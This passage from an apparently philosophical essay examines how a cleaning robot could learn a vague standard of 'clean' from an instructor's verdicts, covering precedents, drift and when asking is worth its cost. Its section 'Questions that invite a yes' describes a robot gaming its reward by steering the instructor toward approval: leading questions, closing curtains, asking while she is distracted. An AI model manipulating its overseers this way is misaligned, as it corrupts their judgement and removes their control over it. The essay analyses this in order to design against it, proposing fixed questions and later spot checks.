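The robot can ask less if it records the instructor's verdicts and treats them as precedents. MacFarlane describes how verdicts narrow the possibilities in a conversation. If the shortest person anyone has called tall is 195 cm, and the tallest person anyone has called not tall is 180 cm, the threshold must lie between them. Suppose the instructor has accepted a table with 8 crumbs and rejected one with 16. Only the cutoffs 8, 10, 12 and 14 remain. If 12 crumbs are stuck in jam, the robot's best option without asking is to clean down to 8, which is certain to satisfy her and is worth 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The two earlier verdicts have raised the value of acting without asking from 0.50 to 0.76. A new yes-or-no question would raise the value to 0.88, a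 gain of only 0.12.

The instructor's earlier answer applies only while her purpose stays the same, so the robot should record what the table was for when she gave it. An answer she gave before putting down a laptop is a poor guide to what she wants before making pastry. She must also remain free to change her mind without defending the new answer against the old one, since the record is there to stop the robot from asking the same question twice.

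### Drift along small steps

Asking the instructor after every two crumbs, starting from the dirty end, is a forced march, so order effects could keep her saying "not clear" for too long. MacFarlane notes that people led by small steps from red patches to orange ones end up feeling that they have called many orange patches red.

Drift can also happen over weeks. If she accepted 12 crumbs on Monday, it is hard to object to 13 on Tuesday. Precedents make this worse if the robot compares each new table only with the last one she accepted. By the end of the month it could be leaving 30 crumbs, which she would have rejected immediately on the first day.

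The robot can avoid some of this by asking for a number at the start or asking about tables out of order. It can also keep a photograph of the first table she accepted and show it next to the new one. If she sees both and still accepts 14 crumbs, that is better evidence that she has changed her standard. The robot also shouldn't accept a small step outside the admissible cutoffs without telling her.

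### Questions that invite a yes

If the robot earns its reward whenever the instructor says yes, it has a reason to ask in whatever way gets that answer. It could close the curtains first, ask while she is on the phone, or say, "That looks much better, doesn't it?"

Suppose a neutral question gets a yes from half of instructors, and a leading one gets a yes from 80 per cent. The robot's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.88. If the instructors had cutoffs in mind, 30 per cent of them have accepted a table they didn't want. The true average value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.58, which is lower than the 0.70 from the neutral question.

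This objection is hardest to answer on the indecision view. If these people had no standard until they spoke, we can't say the leading question made them misreport it, and the extra successes look genuine. But a person can regret a standard she was rushed into. The designer can check whether she still accepts the table when she sits down at it, or whether she would have accepted it with the curtains open.

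The designer can also remove most of the robot's opportunity and incentive to steer the answers. She can write the question herself, include both possible answers, and fix its wording and timing. She can base the reward on later spot checks instead of the answers the robot collects. The off-switch argument also depends on something like this, because a person who approves whatever the robot proposes exercises no control over it.

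### Where asking begins

A robot that asks about borderline tables needs a cutoff for where the borderline region starts. If it asks at 3 crumbs and not at 2, a single crumb again decides what it does. The boundary between clear and borderline tables is itself vague, which is called higher-order vagueness, so no cutoff is obviously right. People also disagree about when an agent should ask. Pochampally had three annotators label 156 scenarios, and they were unanimous on only 79.

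However, the robot only has to ask when the question adds more than it takes away, so it doesn't need to find the exact start of the borderline region. With the last crumbs stuck in jam at 0.06 each, a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question adds the following:

| Crumbs left | Value without asking | Value with the question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
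| 8 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If asking a question subtracts 0.10 from the reward, the robot should ask at 6 crumbs but not at 4. This threshold for asking is still sharp, but misplacing it slightly does little harm. A robot that asks at 4 crumbs loses about 0.01, and one that fails to ask at 6 loses about 0.05. With a hard reward, by contrast, moving the cutoff by one crumb can change the reward for a table from 0 to 1.
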